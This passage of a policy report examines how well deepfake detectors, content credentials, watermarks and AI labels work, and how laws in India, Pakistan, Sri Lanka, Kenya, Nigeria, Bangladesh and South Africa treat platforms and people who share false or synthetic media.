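Language also affects detection, but inconsistently. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) generated speech in 66 languages, of which Swahili was the only African one, and ran 11 detectors on it. Individual detectors caught between 0% and 98% of the Hindi fakes and between 0.2% and 99.6% of the Swahili fakes. The same detector caught the most in both languages, but its equal error rate was about 41% on the data used to set its threshold, so it probably caught many fakes by labelling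 nearly everything fake. The collection had no real speech, so the study could not measure how many genuine Hindi or Swahili speakers that detector would have wrongly flagged.

Fake speech in Hindi or Swahili is probably not inherently harder to detect than fake speech in other languages. Li and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages by difficulty, and neither did *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026), which compared five European languages. Performance seems to depend on the detector and its training data, so training on recordings in local languages and accents should help. Pakistani fact-checkers were short of suitable detectors when Mazhar interviewed them. Fayyaz Hussain of Geo Fact Check said that few tools could analyse Urdu speech and that there was often no original recording for comparison.

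### Most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real files. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 real files, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct.

The same detector does much better on files that people submit because they suspect they are fake. The second row below assumes that 30% of these are synthetic. The third row applies the best result in *Reality Perception Gap* (14% of fakes caught, 1% of real clips flagged) to everyday traffic.

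| Setting, per 10,000 files | Synthetic files | Synthetic files caught | Real files flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday traffic | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Tip line | 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| Everyday traffic, heavily compressed video | 100 | 14 | 99 | 12% |

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, running it on the 585 flagged files would leave 81 fakes and about 25 real files still flagged, so 76% of the remaining flags would be correct. But both detectors may misjudge the same crackly recording, so the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's practice of sending files on to human experts is a sensible precaution.

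The Indian government has introduced two detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). If officials used such tools to search ordinary traffic for illegal posts, the first row of the table would be a better guide to their accuracy than the second. A wrong flag could get a genuine video of police violence removed.

WhatsApp's encryption rules out running a detector on its servers. Software on each phone could scan messages before encryption or after decryption, but it would inspect everyone's private chats, run on phones with little spare power or storage, and produce mostly false alarms.

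Checking only files that a user selects would be less intrusive. WhatsApp's AI assistant can already summarise unread messages on request, using a system that, according to WhatsApp's *Meta AI*, keeps their contents hidden from the company. A "check this voice note" button might work similarly.

### Information attached to the file

A company can attach a record of a file's origin when somebody creates it, instead of looking for traces of AI later. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include media and technology companies. Its records, called content credentials, can state which camera or AI system made a picture, when, and whether anyone has edited it. A digital signature reveals later tampering with the record.

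A valid credential does not show that a picture's message is true, because a real photograph can have a false caption. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the credential standard's designers never meant it to determine authenticity, although some of its advocates have suggested otherwise.

Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the credential, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). WhatsApp compresses ordinary video uploads, so a credential is unlikely to survive there unless the sender attaches the video as a document. Someone who wants to deceive people can also remove it.

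Nearly all genuine files lack a credential. In a 2026 sample of 6,845 images, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* counted 15 with C2PA data, or 0.22%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring people from removing credentials would require distrusting any file without one. That would be especially unfair to villagers with old phones, whose cameras are the least likely to add credentials.

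Invisible watermarks are a more durable alternative. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that the generator makes slight changes to the picture or sound, which a matching program can often detect even after someone alters the file. This works only if the checker has the right program and the generator added a watermark, and a forger can choose a generator that doesn't.

A visible or audible mark is part of the picture or recording, so it survives compression and forwarding. People can notice it without special software, but a forger can crop a logo out of a video or trim a spoken warning from the start of a voice note.

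### Labels on AI-made posts

Platforms use this hidden information to decide which posts to label. In a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, described in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the test images and videos made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some of the images from Meta's own AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Meta stores the information in a different format, which those platforms apparently do not read.

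Meta requires users to label realistic AI-made video and audio on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not require this for images, though it may label them itself, and it acknowledges that not all AI content can be identified. In some countries, WhatsApp has begun to let administrators of channels, which are one-way broadcast feeds, label AI-made posts. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* describes the label as a feature for channels, so it does not cover private chats such as the family groups where the cleaner in Delhi gets most of her videos.

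Labelling only some fakes could make the unlabelled ones more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect from fact-checkers' warnings, in an experiment with 5,271 Americans recruited online. People rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate when some other false headlines carried one than when no headline did. In a second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect. The warnings were about truth and the headlines were not AI-made, so the result may not apply to AI labels.

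AI labels can also make people doubt true information. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People mostly assumed that the label meant AI had written the headline without human supervision. A similar label on a truthful health lesson could therefore put off some viewers, although the experiment tested only text, not video or audio.

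Neither experiment was designed for people who read little, and neither tested an icon or a spoken label. The closest evidence comes from the Delhi health trial, where about half of the viewers thought the presenter was a real woman despite her spoken introduction. They may have missed it, forgotten it or not understood what an artificial person was. A spoken label would probably need to be repeated and use plainer words, such as "a computer made this voice; the minister did not say this". An icon, like WhatsApp's double arrow, would help only people who had learned its meaning.

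### India's duties on platforms

India's rules deal with synthetic media more directly than the older cybercrime laws elsewhere in the region. They took effect on 20 February 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*). They cover audio and visual material made or altered with software to seem real, but exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. Platforms must label covered content clearly and, where possible, attach permanent information that helps trace it.

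An earlier draft of India's rules for AI content would have required the label to fill 10% of the picture. The final version requires only a "prominent" label (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). AI-generated audio must begin with a spoken disclosure, which suits people who cannot read a label.

In India, platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid government or court notice, down from 36. The junior technology minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in August that they have two hours to deal with complaints about nudity or impersonation (Prokerala, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). A platform that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

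The three-hour deadline starts only when the notice arrives, and a fast-moving rumour can reach most of a WhatsApp network in that time. Removing a post from Facebook also does not delete copies people have already saved or sent in private chats.

Early enforcement looks weak, since the unlabelled election videos that The Quint found and the October warning about welfare-scheme deepfakes both came after the rules took effect. But there is no comparable count from before the rules, so these cases do not show that the rules had no effect.

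Free-speech advocates fear that platforms will remove parody, satire and political criticism because they have no time to review it properly. Singh adds that users have little chance to challenge an order before the content disappears. Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral.

Part of the dispute is about who can send the notices. Indian law has two routes for taking down posts, outlined in Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows the government to block content on specified grounds, while Section 79 concerns unlawful content and a platform's safe harbour. Officials send Section 79 notices through a portal called Sahyog. X challenged the portal in court as a tool of censorship, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025.

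The short deadline makes most sense for sexual images, because delay hurts the victim and a reviewer can often see the problem immediately. It is much harder to justify for a disputed recording of a politician, which experts may need days to assess.

### Crimes that cover people who share

Labelling rules apply to companies with lawyers, but other laws make it a crime for individuals to publish or pass on false information. These laws could affect a first-time internet user who forwards a cloned voice in good faith. The table gives the main provisions as passed or last amended. None of the listed offences is limited to AI-made content.

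| Country | Law | What the offence requires | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Section 353, Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (criminal code), 2023 | Spreading false information with intent to cause public alarm, or where alarm is likely; good faith with reasonable grounds is a defence | 3 years |
| Pakistan | Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), amended 2025 | Spreading information that the person knows or has reason to believe is false, and that is likely to cause fear or unrest | 3 years |
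| Sri Lanka | Online Safety Act, 2024 | Communicating a knowingly false statement that threatens security, health or public order | 5 years |
| Kenya | Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018 | Knowingly publishing false information that causes panic or violence, or is likely to damage a reputation | 10 years |
| Nigeria | Cybercrimes Act, amended 2024 | Sending a knowingly false message in order to cause disorder or endanger life | 3 years |

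Federal investigators in Pakistan arrested people over the deepfake of Punjab's chief minister. Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy told Mazhar that PECA "was never designed to tackle synthetic media" and had become a censorship tool. Accountability Lab Pakistan argues that governments often suppress speech in the name of regulating falsehood. The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, has called for an ethical framework for AI that would limit disinformation without discouraging innovation, but this does not address the complaint about arrests.

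Sri Lanka's act also created a commission that can order people and platforms to remove false statements, normally within 24 hours. Critics objected that officials would decide what was true. The minister who introduced the law, Tiran Alles, said it was aimed at fraud, abuse and threats to security, not at the media or political opponents.

Kenyan bloggers challenged their country's law as soon as it passed. The High Court upheld it in 2020 and the bloggers appealed, so the false-information offences have been in dispute for most of the time since it passed. Also in 2020, police used the law to arrest the blogger Robert Alai over posts about COVID-19.

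Nigeria narrowed the cyberstalking offence in its Cybercrimes Act after the court of the Economic Community of West African States ruled in 2022 that the earlier wording violated free expression. Police still detained the investigative reporter Daniel Ojukwu under the amended act in May 2024.

Bangladesh replaced its Digital Security Act with the Cyber Security Act in 2023, but critics considered the new law little better. In May 2025 an interim government replaced that law with an ordinance that dropped nine offences and covered crimes committed with AI. The government's law adviser, Asif Nazrul, said that about 95% of cases had been brought under those nine offences. An ordinance lapses unless the next parliament adopts it. Bangladesh elected a new parliament in February 2026, so the text may have changed since.

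South Africa takes a narrower approach. Its Cybercrimes Act of 2020 makes it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, even a simulated one, so it covers sexual deepfakes. The Electoral Act bans false information intended to influence an election. A wider ban on deceptive statements about COVID-19 ended with the pandemic emergency. Most ordinary rumours are therefore not crimes, but the law protects victims of sexual deepfakes, which do severe harm even when nobody believes they are real.

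Most of these offences require knowledge or intent, which should protect someone who shares a kidnapping warning she sincerely believes. But police may still seize her phone or detain her for several nights, and she may lose wages, before a court considers what she knew. The best-known cases involve journalists and bloggers, so they are a poor guide to how often police charge ordinary users.

Pakistan's phrase "has reason to believe" gives senders the least protection. A prosecutor could argue that a "Forwarded many times" label, or a fact-check posted in the same group, gave the sender reason to doubt the message. A sender who cannot read might have seen both without understanding them.
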